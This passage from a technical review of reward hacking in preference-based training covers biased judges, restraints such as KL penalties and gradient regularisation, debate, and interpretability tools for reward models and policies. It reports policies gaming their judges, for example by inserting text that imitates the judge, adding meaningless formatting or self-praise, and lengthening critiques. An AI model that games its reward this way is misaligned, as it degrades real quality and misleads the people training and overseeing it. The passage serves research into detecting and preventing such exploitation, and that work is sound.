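The preprints by Wang and by Lyu, Zhao and Qin both used maths problems with known answers and no KL penalty. In an experiment on cheerful stories, no story is simply wrong, so there is no false-positive rate to measure. Instead, the labeller errs when it gives more weight to some feature than the experimenter would. A KL penalty would also slow the policy's movement towards that feature, so the speed of exploitation in these studies is a poor guide to its speed in a run with a penalty.

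The idea behind exposure should still apply. Suppose a feature appears in a share p of the policy's responses and raises the average reward by m. The average advantage of responses with the feature is (1 − p) · m, so the initial push towards it is

p · (1 − p) · m.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin tested a similar score, which multiplies a pattern's frequency by how far its acceptance rate exceeds the average. This score also identified every winner in the main runs and the six low-share runs.

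Suppose 10% of stories end with an exclamation mark, which adds 0.3 to the reward, and 1% call the child a little hero, which adds 1.5. The initial push is 0.027 towards the exclamation mark and 0.015 towards the little hero, so the policy will probably start using exclamation marks more often first. With enough training, the size of the bonus matters more. With β at 0.1 and the two features independent, the optimal policy ends 69% of its stories with an exclamation mark and calls the child a little hero in nearly all of them. An experimenter who stops early could therefore study a different bias from one who trains to convergence.

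Pairwise labels also hide the rise in score, because a labeller comparing two responses from the current policy picks one even if both are bad. The experimenter can compare new responses with responses from the reference model to see the rise. If the labeller prefers the new ones 90% of the time and a person prefers them 55% of the time, the policy has probably learned something that only the labeller favours.

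A policy can exploit a judge faster when the judge compares two responses than when it marks one at a time. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, where they tried pairwise comparison on maths problems as a possible remedy. The policy could exploit the judge because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, offer more direct evidence on open-ended tasks. They trained Qwen3-4B to follow instructions and answer health questions, with a 27-billion-parameter model scoring the responses against a rubric. They then added a known bias by giving a 0.5 bonus to any response with a chosen feature, such as certain words, a blessing or self-praise. Because they also recorded the score without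 the bonus, they could see when the policy began producing the feature in ways that lowered quality.

The policy exploited the added bias in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation tended to start earlier when the feature was more common in good responses than in poor ones. On the instruction task, certain words were slightly more common in good responses, and the policy began exploiting them at step 116. The odds of self-praise were only about half as high in good responses as in poor ones, and exploitation began at step 478. This pattern could explain why length and detail are persistent problems, since good answers often have both and ordinary training would make them more common anyway.

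Exploitation also reduced abilities that the bonus didn't target. After training on instructions with the unbiased judge, the model scored 33 on a separate test of instruction following. The three models that exploited a bias on that task scored between 24 and 27, below the untrained model's 32. The unbiased judge was also a language model, so its scores only approximate quality.

### Restraining the policy

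The KL penalty is the standard defence, but Gao and colleagues found that, at a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably improving the gold score. It works much like stopping the run earlier, which can still prevent severe exploitation of the labeller.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested another restraint. They argue that a policy often exploits a reward at a narrow peak, where a small change in a response makes the score drop sharply. True quality rarely changes so abruptly. Gradient regularisation steers training away from such peaks by subtracting a multiple of the squared length of the policy gradient from the objective. To save compute, the program calculates the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it, and calculates it again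 on the same responses. The difference between the two gradients shows how sharply the reward surface curves.

One experiment trained two Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that saw the correct answer and gave a score from 1 to 5. It also trained the same policies with a rule-based reward. The table gives test accuracy.

| Restraint | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge | 0.5B, rule | 1.5B, rule |
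|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Without a restraint, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy lost almost all its ability, even though the judge was given the answer. The smaller policy's responses filled up with meaningless formatting when it was trained without a restraint. Gradient regularisation did best in every column, but even with it, a policy trained on the judge did worse than an unrestrained policy trained on the rule. Only the 0.5-billion-parameter results come from repeated runs, with three seeds each.

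The method also improved win rates on open-ended instructions. For a 3-billion-parameter policy, the win rate was 59.2%, compared with 52.8% for the KL penalty. GPT-4.1 Nano both labelled the training preferences and judged the final outputs, so this test can't detect biases that the policy learned from GPT-4.1 Nano.

The method's proof assumes that responses vary continuously, but text is discrete. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that gradient regularisation may favour a broad region where the reward is wrong. Length bias could create such a region, since a labeller that prefers long responses may rate slightly longer ones almost as highly. The method therefore seems more promising against meaningless formatting than against a consistent bias in the labeller's preferences.

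### Improving the judge

A stronger judge helped in Wang's experiment, but even the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model eventually accepted about half of the wrong answers. Zhou tested whether other judges would catch the errors that a 4-billion-parameter policy had learned to make. A 14-billion-parameter judge accepted 77% of the wrong answers after training, up from 57% before. When three judges from different families all had to accept an answer, 55% of the wrong ones still passed. The judges tended to miss the same errors, so requiring them to agree removed fewer errors than it would have if their mistakes were independent.

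Wang found less overlap. Wrong answers that fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge were barely more likely than ordinary wrong answers to fool a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, though those that fooled the larger Qwen judges were somewhat more likely to. A judge from another family is therefore useful for checking a run, but its approval is only weak evidence that the answers are correct.

Changing the judge's procedure had a much larger effect. When Zhou's judge had to commit to its own answer before it used the policy's, its false-positive rate fell from 72% to 1%. Telling the judge to recalculate did not help, because the policy's answer still influenced its result. If the judge reaches its own answer independently and accepts only an exact match, its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate, which is 40% for a judge that solves 60% of the problems. The method also needs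 answers that can match exactly, so a labeller can't use it to judge which of two stories is more cheerful.

Removing weaknesses one by one is less effective than it sounds. Lyu, Zhao and Qin used a rule to block one pattern in each of four runs. In two runs, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, which did not change the pattern the policy ended up exploiting. In the other two, they blocked that exploited pattern, and the policy took up another only 10 or 20 steps later than before. Before relying on a patch, an experimenter should check which pattern is next in order of exposure.

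Spotting exploitation early limits the damage. Wang, Hao and colleagues built a language model agent that searches the training log for the step at which exploitation began, but doesn't propose a fix. It was given the prompts, responses, rubrics and combined scores, but not the added bonus. Its best version detected all six cases and was off by 20 steps on average, mostly because it was 82 steps late in one run. Simpler monitors that looked at each step separately missed three of the six. For a small project, this suggests comparing early and late responses to the same prompts, which makes a new habit easier to notice.

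### Debate

Kenton and colleagues trained the same policy weights in two opposing roles. One copy of the policy solves a maths problem and another writes a short critique of the solution. A frozen judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. If the solution earns a reward of r, the critique earns 1 − r, so the critic earns more by exposing errors that the judge would otherwise miss.

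The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, far larger than anything in a toy experiment, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Without a critic, the policy learned to insert comments that imitated the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the answer key. The stability may be more valuable than the two extra points, because an experimenter without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

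Debate gives the policy a second way to exploit the judge. In early tests without a word limit, the critiques grew longer and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Training was slower too, partly because only half of each batch taught the policy to solve problems.

Kenton and colleagues expect subjective tasks to be harder, since there is no objective answer to contradict a persuasive argument. A small policy has a more basic problem. Its critiques have to be good enough to inform the judge, and a one-layer model can't write a useful critique. Using a larger model as the critic may not solve this, because in the team's preliminary tests, critics that didn't train alongside the policy did no better than no critic.

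## Reading the preferences out of the labels and the reward model

The labels and the reward model help explain what an experimenter later finds in the policy. Suppose a policy starts writing longer stories. If the labels favour length, the policy may have learned this preference from the labeller. If only the reward model favours length, the preference arose during reward model training. If neither does, the cause may be the algorithm used to train the policy.

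It makes sense to study the labels and the reward model before training a policy, because anyone can read the labelled text and the reward model produces one number per response, not a distribution over thousands of tokens. The audit described earlier tests for biases the experimenter already suspects, such as length. The methods below can also find preferences that nobody thought to test for.

### Turning labels back into principles

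Constitutional AI uses written principles to produce labels. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) did the reverse and looked for a short list of principles that would let a language model reproduce an existing set of labels.

Their method shows a language model one labelled pair at a time and has it propose rules that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". A clustering step groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. The model then applies every remaining rule to every pair, choosing the first response, the second, or "not relevant". The method discards rules that are wrong more often than right or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the others by correct choices minus incorrect ones, and the top few, usually five, become the constitution.

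To test a constitution, the team gave it to a language model and measured how often the model's choices matched the original labels. They compared this with how often the same model matched the labels when it picked the response it judged better without a constitution.

| Labels | Model | Without constitution | With constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary tastes, such as cats over dogs | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38% | 87% |
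| Truthful, helpful and polite answers | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 92% |
| The same, reversed | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 84% |
| Human choices from AlpacaEval | GPT-4o | 73% | 68% |
| The same, reversed | GPT-4o | 27% | 66% |

Each figure is an average over six runs. The first three rows use only 30 pairs each, and the team tested those constitutions on the same pairs that had produced them. The AlpacaEval rows use 65 pairs that the method had not seen. When the team picked rules at random from the clusters instead of checking them, agreement on the arbitrary tastes fell from 87% to 52%, about the same as guessing.

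Labels from a language model are a difficult case for this method because a similar model may reproduce them well without any constitution, as in the second and fourth rows. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that the principles are right. Reversing the labels first makes the effect of a constitution easier to see, but only partly solves the problem. On the reversed AlpacaEval labels, taking the opposite of GPT-4o's usual choice gave 72% agreement, compared with 66% for the constitution. Some of the constitution's agreement could therefore come from telling the model, in effect, to pick the worse response.

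The scores for individual rules are more useful in a small project, because the experimenter already knows which principle the labeller was given and can look for others. On 5,115 human choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, a rule favouring the "overly lengthy" response applied to 97% of pairs and matched the human choice in 57% of those. On AlpacaEval, a rule favouring numbered lists was right more often (73%) but applied to only 12% of pairs.

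Findeis and colleagues warn that very different constitutions can fit the same labels equally well, and that a rule can match the labels without having caused them. Failing to find a harmful rule also doesn't show that the labels are free of one. The method is cheap to repeat, at about five cents for a run on 30 pairs and about two dollars for a run on the AlpacaEval sample.

### Finding features that predict the labels

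*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder instead of having a language model guess at reasons. An embedding model turns each response in a pair into a vector, and the difference between the two vectors represents how the responses differ. The sparse autoencoder rewrites this difference using 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A feature's value is positive when the first response has more of it and negative when the second does.

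A language model reads five pairs with large values of a feature and describes how the responses differ, for example "uses emojis". A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the team keeps the feature only if these judgements correlate with the feature's values. A logistic regression then estimates how much each feature changes the chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant.

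The first two steps don't use the labels, so they show only which preferences the pairs could measure. The regression shows which preferences the labels express. This matters when designing a toy dataset, because if the small model never writes a sad ending, the labels can't show whether the labeller dislikes sad endings, and the reward model's score for one will be an extrapolation.

Across seven datasets, the features predicted the labels with an average AUC of 0.67. AUC is the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. A 3-billion-parameter reward model reached 0.77, so the readable features captured about two-thirds of what it could predict. On five datasets, 43 of the method's top 50 features were statistically significant predictors, compared with 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI.

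A feature can predict the labels and still mislead the experimenter. In one dataset, responses that mentioned environmental sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. After reading the examples, Movva and colleagues thought this was probably because sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model could still learn to penalise the topic everywhere.

They also showed that changing the labels changes the reward model. Chatbot Arena users tended to vote against refusals, even when the other response was harmful. A reward model trained on these votes chose the safe response on only 8.9% of safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%. Reversing the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest raised accuracy to 46.2%, with no detectable loss elsewhere. A small project can use the same test to check whether a group of labels caused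 a particular behaviour in its reward model.

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) applied this method to AI labels. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each judged about 27,700 pairs. All three favoured answers built around concrete structures and measurable processes over answers that embraced flexibility and uncertainty, while people tended to prefer the latter. On academic questions from Reddit, GPT-5.1 preferred longer and more formal answers than the site's users did.

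Of the 32 features, 18 had descriptions that passed the test. Together the features predicted the judges' choices with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.66. A neural network trained directly on those choices reached 0.81 to 0.84, but at most 6 of the 32 features extracted from it were interpretable. The readable features therefore captured less than half of what was predictable about the judges, so a list of them is a poor basis for claiming that a labeller has no other biases.

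An experimenter with an AI labeller can test a suspected preference by editing responses and asking the labeller again, as in the padding test for length. This isn't possible when the labels came from people who voted on a website years ago. For one-word responses, counting how often each word wins can replace the sparse autoencoder, because it gives the same information. For longer responses, *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a free Python toolkit, measures which personality traits a feedback dataset encourages.

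### Looking inside a reward model

A reward model may exaggerate a pattern in the labels, miss it, or learn something easier to detect instead. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) examined a GPT-J reward model trained on the human choices in HH-RLHF. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of six layers, with about 32,000 features per layer, and looked for features that affected the reward.

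They began with the 2,000 pairs in which the reward model scored the preferred and rejected responses furthest apart. Removing every feature in turn would have taken too long, so they first estimated the effects with attribution patching. In its simplest form, attribution patching multiplies a feature's activation by the gradient of the reward with respect to that activation. If the activation is 3.0 and the gradient is −0.4, the feature contributes about −1.2, and removing it should raise the reward by about 1.2.

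This estimate assumes the reward changes linearly with each feature, which is only roughly true. The researchers therefore took the 300 features with the largest estimates, set each to zero in a separate run, and measured the actual change in reward. They also read the texts where a feature mattered most and wrote new responses to test what it detected.

One feature in the reward model was active on "I don't know". Removing it raised the reward of one preferred response from 4.79 to 6.02 and left the rejected response's reward unchanged, because the feature wasn't active there. Other features lowered the reward for web addresses and repeated text. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its reward. Telling the user "You're right" and admitting a mistake also raised the reward, even when the original answer had been correct. Many features looked sensible, such as those for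 correct grammar and staying on topic.

The features didn't explain all of the difference in reward. Removing three features linked to apologies lowered the score of the apologetic answers, but not to the level of the plain ones. Removing the five strongest features for web addresses also left a gap in reward. Some features that seemed important, including ones active on film titles and famous names, didn't lead to any edit that changed the reward as expected.

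According to a reader's comment on the post, in the training pairs where only one response contained "https://", that response was rejected 940 times and preferred 199 times. For "I don't know", it was rejected 230 times and preferred 165 times. The reward model's low scores for web addresses therefore match a strong pattern in the training data, but the pattern for "I don't know" is much weaker. The reader also suggested that the reward model might score ordinary responses more sensibly than the short artificial ones in the tests.

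Another commenter asked whether reading high-scoring responses and editing them would have found the same biases without a sparse autoencoder. That might well have worked for biases as obvious as these. The reply was that the autoencoder's features also reveal accidental changes to a response. For example, someone who shortens an answer to test for length bias may also remove its final full stop, which affects the reward separately.

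A toy reward model without MLPs or a final normalisation layer is easier to analyse because its reward splits into exact contributions from each attention head, just as a token's score does. Sparse autoencoders are more useful when the model has several layers or MLPs that are hard to interpret directly.

### A reward model with readable parts

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the features into the reward model, which they call SARM. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, then removed the layers above it. The remaining network turns a response into feature activations z₁, z₂ and so on, and the reward is

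r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …,

with one learned weight for each feature. Training on preference pairs adjusts these weights and the layers below the autoencoder, while the part that computes the features stays fixed.

The largest version, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, slightly above GPT-4.1's 72.3. The two smaller versions scored 62.5 and 64.2. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the largest version's score to 68.4, so the learned features helped accuracy. Changing the weight of one safety-related feature raised the rewards of good responses to safety prompts and left other rewards almost unchanged.

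A feature's exact weight doesn't establish what the feature means. GPT-4o described one positively weighted feature as "ethical considerations", but the texts that activated it included a closing line inviting further questions. The positive weight might therefore reward polite endings as well as ethical considerations. The layers below the autoencoder also change during training, so a feature may no longer detect what it originally did. Zhang and colleagues produced their descriptions after this training, which reduces the problem.

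*SparseRM* (2025) also builds a small reward model from sparse autoencoder features, to avoid expensive fine-tuning. For questions about truthfulness, four of its ten most prominent features in Gemma 2 9B related to judging whether a statement is correct. One was described as "WRONG, untrue remarks" and another as joking and pranks. A small project could use this approach with a pretrained model whose features other researchers have already described.

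### A worked example with three features

A linear reward with three features shows how a labeller's bias ends up in the weights. Suppose each story scores 1 or 0 for being on topic, for being cheerful, and for being long. The experimenter wants on-topic stories most and cheerful ones next, and doesn't care about length. The labeller shares the first two preferences but also likes long stories.

The experimenter collects 1,000 pairs of responses that differ only in topic, 1,000 that differ only in mood and 1,000 that differ only in length. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a feature's weight is the log-odds that the response with the feature wins.

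| Feature | Wins out of 1,000 | Fitted weight | Intended weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| On topic | 881 | ln(881/119) = 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Cheerful | 731 | ln(731/269) = 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Long | 690 | ln(690/310) = 0.8 | 0 |

The bias is the weight of 0.8 on length. Its standard error is about 0.07, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. If one on-topic story is short and cheerful and another is long and gloomy, their rewards differ by only 0.2, and the labeller picks the cheerful one 55% of the time. The weights alone don't show that 0.8 is a mistake, so the experimenter has to compare it with the intended weight or with a weight fitted to hand-labelled pairs.

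The bias is harder to see when features occur together. Suppose that, among pairs with only one cheerful story, the cheerful story is also the only long one in 60% of pairs, and the two stories have the same length in the other 40%. The labeller then picks the cheerful story with probability 0.6 × σ(1.8) + 0.4 × σ(1.0), or 0.81. If the reward includes cheerfulness but not length, its weight for cheerfulness is 1.43 instead of 1.0, so the length bias looks like a stronger preference for cheerful stories.

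If every cheerful story is long and every gloomy one is short, even a model with both features can't separate the effects of tone and length. The labels determine only the sum of the two weights, 1.8. One reward model could assign all of it to cheerfulness and another all of it to length, and both would fit the labels equally well. If the policy then wrote a long, gloomy story, their scores for it would differ by 1.8. Collecting pairs in which cheerfulness and length don't go together, such as short cheerful stories against long gloomy ones, solves this problem.

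### A rewarded feature may never reach the policy

A feature can strongly affect the reward without changing the policy much, because the change also depends on how often the reference model produces that feature. Suppose the reference model's stories are on topic 90% of the time, cheerful 20% of the time and long 1% of the time, and these features occur independently. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of each feature by e^(w/β), where w is the feature's weight in the reward.

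| Feature | Weight | Before training | Optimal policy, β = 0.5 | Optimal policy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On topic | 2.0 | 90% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| Cheerful | 1.0 | 20% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| Long | 0.8 | 1% | 5% | 97% |

With the same length bias, long stories stay rare at one value of β, while nearly all stories are long at the other. A short run may not reach either optimum. It will probably make stories more cheerful before it makes them longer, because cheerful stories start out far more common and the two weights are similar.

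The reward model's features also don't determine how the policy will earn the reward. A feature described as "cheerful" might respond to a happy ending, the word "laughed" or an exclamation mark, and a small policy will probably learn whichever is easiest to write. The policy may also exploit a feature missing from the experimenter's list. The list is still worth writing down before training, as a set of predictions to test against the policy.

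## Finding what training changed inside the policy

The policy and the reference model have the same architecture and started from the same weights, so an experimenter can compare them piece by piece. Comparing their outputs first makes sense because it is quick and shows which behaviour needs explaining. Comparing weights, components and features takes longer but can show how the network produces that behaviour.

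### Where the outputs diverge

The experimenter samples a few hundred responses from the policy, runs the models from before and after training over this same text, and compares their next-token probabilities at every position. If each model wrote its own continuation instead, one different word near the start could change everything after it, including places where training had no effect.

The KL divergence at each position shows where the models differ most. Suppose that after "Tom lost his ball. He felt", the reference model gives "sad" a probability of 0.6 and "happy" 0.1, while the policy gives them 0.2 and 0.5. All other words keep the same probabilities. The divergence is

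0.2 · ln(0.2 / 0.6) + 0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.1) = 0.58.

If the probability of a full stop at the next position rises from 0.90 to 0.92 and that of a comma falls from 0.10 to 0.08, the divergence there is about 0.002, so nearly all of the change is in the word for Tom's feeling. Summing these divergences along each response and averaging over the policy's responses gives the KL divergence that the training objective penalises, so the comparison accounts for all of the policy's drift.

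The policy's own responses contain few examples of what it has stopped writing. To find such examples, the experimenter can run both models over the reference model's responses and look for tokens to which the policy assigns a much lower probability than the reference model does.

Comparing outputs can also show that a behaviour has become less common without disappearing. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 medium less toxic. Given the prompt "You are such a piece of", the original model's most likely next word was an expletive. After training, the expletive was third, behind "work" and "art".

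Outputs alone can't identify the mechanism. The policy in the example might have raised the probability of "happy" after every "felt", or it might treat losing a toy differently from other events. Testing prompts such as "Tom found his ball. He felt" would help separate these explanations, but many different circuits could still produce the same probabilities.

### How much the weights changed

Subtracting the reference model's weights from the policy's shows exactly what training changed. The difficulty is interpreting millions of small differences.

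Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models with at least 7 billion parameters before and after training. They counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001.

| Training | Model | Unchanged weights |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Tulu 3 8B | 81.4% |
| DPO | Tulu 3 70B | 95.2% |
| PPO | Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 80.8% |
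| GRPO | DeepSeekMath 7B | 68.5% |
| GRPO | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 86.0% |
| DPO on unfamiliar responses | Zephyr 7B | 7.7% |

Ordinary SFT left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged. The last row suggests that the share of unchanged weights depends mainly on how close the training text is to what the model already writes. SFT on a model's own selected responses also left most weights unchanged. The KL penalty made almost no difference. In a GRPO experiment, 69.8% of weights stayed the same with the usual restraints and 68.8% without them.

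The changed weights were spread fairly evenly over the layers. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a DPO run but trained only the weights that had changed the first time, the resulting policy was nearly identical to the one from the first run. Two DPO runs with different seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance.

Much of the apparent sparsity in the weight changes from preference training comes from rounding, so it is not good evidence that training edits a small circuit and leaves the rest of the network alone. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO. About 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, but after rounding to bfloat16, about 99% of the weights were the same as before the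 step.

In bfloat16, a weight must move by roughly 1/256 of its size before its stored value changes. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. A typical update in their runs was about 0.000003, so it would take about 26 updates in the same direction to change the stored value. Most training programs keep a more precise copy of the weights in which these small updates accumulate.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, counted the changed weights again, using a tolerance that scales with each weight's size. In models trained with GRPO and related algorithms, 36% to 92% of the weights were unchanged, with the lowest percentages in 1.5-billion-parameter models. Raising the learning rate removed most of this sparsity. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) reports that the optimiser also matters, with plain gradient descent changing far fewer weights than AdamW, which takes relatively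 larger steps for weights with small gradients.

A toy policy trained with 32-bit numbers would probably show a change in almost every weight, so counting the changed weights would reveal little. Ignoring changes below a fixed tolerance can hide changes that affect the model's behaviour. In the toxicity experiment, the weights changed by less than 0.00001 on average, so Mukherjee and colleagues' rule would count a typical weight as unchanged, even though the model's toxicity score fell by more than half.

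There is better evidence that the changes occur in predictable places. Zhu and colleagues compared five policies trained from one 1.5-billion-parameter model with different data and algorithms. In one layer's query matrix, 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance. This excess overlap disappeared when the researchers rotated the model's weights without changing its outputs. The location of the changes therefore depends on how pretraining happened to arrange the weights.

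Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, offer a reason. A weight's Fisher information, F, is the average squared derivative of a response's log-probability with respect to that weight. It measures how sensitive the model's own responses are to the weight. For reinforcement learning, the size of the expected gradient g on the weight satisfies

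|g| ≤ s · √F,

where s is the standard deviation of the reward among responses to the same prompt. If s is 0.5 and F is 0.0004, the gradient can be no larger than 0.01.

F can be small for a weight that has a large effect on the logits. Suppose a weight raises the scores of "tea" and "coffee" equally after "She drank a cup of". If those are the only likely words, changing the weight barely affects the probabilities, so it does little to improve the training objective.

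The team tested this on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with Dr. GRPO. They selected the 0.1% of weights with the highest F before training and trained only those. This gave 85% of the improvement on maths problems that came from training every weight, and selecting 5% of the weights gave 99%. Random selections of the same size did much worse, but other selections might support the new behaviour equally well.

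F depends on the model and the prompts but not on the reward. Training one policy for cheerfulness and another for formality could therefore change many of the same weights, and a map of those weights would be little help in identifying which preference each policy had learned.

For a toy policy, a more useful first measure is the size of each matrix's change divided by the size of the original matrix. The experimenter can then put the reference model's version of one matrix back into the policy and measure the behaviour again. Suppose 20% of the reference model's stories and 80% of the policy's are cheerful. If restoring one MLP matrix lowers the policy's share to 30%, that matrix's change is necessary for 50 of the 60 percentage points that training added. The points for each matrix needn't add up to 60, because the effect of one matrix's change can depend on the others.

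### Copying activations between the models

Activation patching narrows the search to particular components on particular prompts. The experimenter runs both models on the same prompt and saves their activations, then runs the reference model again with one activation replaced by the policy's. If the reference model now behaves more like the policy, the copied activation carries some of what training changed.

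The behaviour needs a numerical measure, such as the logit of "happy" minus the logit of "sad". The patching score is then

(patched difference − reference difference) / (policy difference − reference difference).

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it reproduced the policy's full preference. The numbers below are invented.

| Activations copied into the reference model | Logit difference | Score |
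|---|---|---|
| None | −0.50 | 0 |
| Head A | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| Head B | 0.00 | 0.2 |
| Heads A and B | 1.75 | 0.9 |
| The policy itself, for comparison | 2.00 | 1 |

The two heads score 0.9 together, but their separate scores add up to 0.6. A later component, such as an MLP, may respond more strongly when both heads change.

The experimenter should also patch in the opposite direction. Suppose copying the reference model's activation for head A into the policy lowers the logit difference from 2.0 to 1.7, which removes only 12% of the shift. Head A can produce 40% of the shift by itself, but most of the shift remains without it, probably because other components have similar effects.

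Curt Tigges did a full comparison of this kind for EleutherAI, a research group that develops open language models. He started with a version of GPT-2 small that wrote film reviews, then used PPO to make the reviews negative. The reward was a small classifier's probability that the sentiment was negative. He analysed the result with TransformerLens, a software library Nanda created for reading and changing a model's activations.

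For the prompt "This movie was really", the original model's logit for "bad" was 0.089 lower than its logit for "good", so "bad" was 0.91 times as likely as "good". In the trained policy, the logit for "bad" was 2.016 higher, which made "bad" 7.5 times as likely as "good".

Tigges first calculated each layer's contribution to this difference. The two models matched until layer 10, the second-to-last of the 12 layers (numbered from 0). The MLP in layer 10 had by far the largest effect, and attention heads 4 and 9 in that layer also behaved differently in the two models.

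He then copied activations from the policy into the original model. When he patched one head at a time, the largest changes came from layer 11, especially head 10. He suspected that these heads were responding to changes in layer 10, so he patched heads 4 and 9 of that layer together. This made the original model predict "bad" instead of "good".

This result is weaker than it sounds because the original model was almost evenly split between the two words, so a shift of just over 0.089 was enough to change its prediction. On the patching scale, that is 0.089 / 2.105, or about 0.04. The two heads could therefore reverse the prediction while reproducing only about 4% of the policy's preference. Tigges notes that the heads didn't recover all of that preference.

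The software trained only the last two layers and froze the rest, so the difference could not have appeared anywhere else. Patching also showed a strong effect at position 4 in the prompt, which Tigges describes as the word "very". The prompt doesn't contain that word. Once the software has added its start marker, position 4 is the final word, "really". The model predicts the next word from that position, so a strong effect there is expected.

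One advantage of freezing the earlier layers is that layer 10 receives the same input in both models, so any difference in its heads' outputs must come from their own weights. In layer 11, a head's output may differ merely because its input has changed. Training the whole network creates this ambiguity in every layer after the first.

The analysis covers one prompt and one pair of words, so it is best read as a demonstration of the method, which was Tigges's stated purpose. A stronger version would use dozens of prompts and measure the sentiment of whole responses, because a head that changes one adjective might have little effect on the rest of a review.

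### Probing for the reward signal

Patching requires the experimenter to choose a behaviour and a place to look. A probe instead tests whether some information can be read from the activations. It is a small model, often linear, that predicts a label from activations.

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues used probes to estimate the feedback a trained policy had learned (*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, 2023). They define a learned feedback pattern as a change in activations during RLHF that improves performance on the training task. If the pattern gives the word "precious" a negative value when the reward gave it a positive one, the policy has presumably learned something different from the intended preference.

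Three of the team's policies had 70 to 160 million parameters, close to the size of GPT-2 small. The team trained them with PPO to write positive film reviews. The reward came from a sentiment dictionary in which people had rated words from −4 to 4, so the team knew the true value of each word.

The team chose the five MLP layers whose weights had changed most and trained sparse autoencoders on their activations. They then wrote sets of three similar sentences, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". They set the value of "great" to the distance between the activations for "great" and "okay", and the value of "awful" to the negative of the distance between the activations for "awful" and "okay". They trained a linear probe to predict these values from the autoencoders' outputs and compared its predictions with the dictionary.

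They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs ranked in the correct order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. The best policy had a tau of 0.093, which means the probe ranked about 55% of pairs correctly. The other two scored 0.042 and 0.023, and neither result was statistically significant.

The probes did much better at identifying whether a word was positive or negative, getting 76% to 92% correct. This accuracy is hard to reconcile with the tau values. For the policy with the highest tau, the probe got the sign right for 82% of positive words and 91% of negative ones. If the dictionary contains roughly equal numbers of each, that alone should give a tau above 0.3, even if the probe ranked the words within each group at random. The two tests may have used different sets of words.

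In a separate experiment, Marks and colleagues trained policies with DPO, some to be helpful and harmless and others to be toxic. Probes classified positive and negative examples with at least 99.8% accuracy. But one class was harmful text and the other harmless, a difference that a language model may represent before any preference training. The main results don't include the same probe on the untuned models, so they can't show that DPO created or strengthened the signal the probes detected.

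The team also tested whether the PPO policies used the features it had found. GPT-4 picked the sparse autoencoder features that seemed relevant to sentiment, and the team set them to zero. Average reward fell from 2.07 to 1.96 for one policy and from 1.95 to 1.69 for another, and stayed at 1.43 for the third. The features therefore had at most a modest effect on what the policies wrote.

### A reward signal is not a goal

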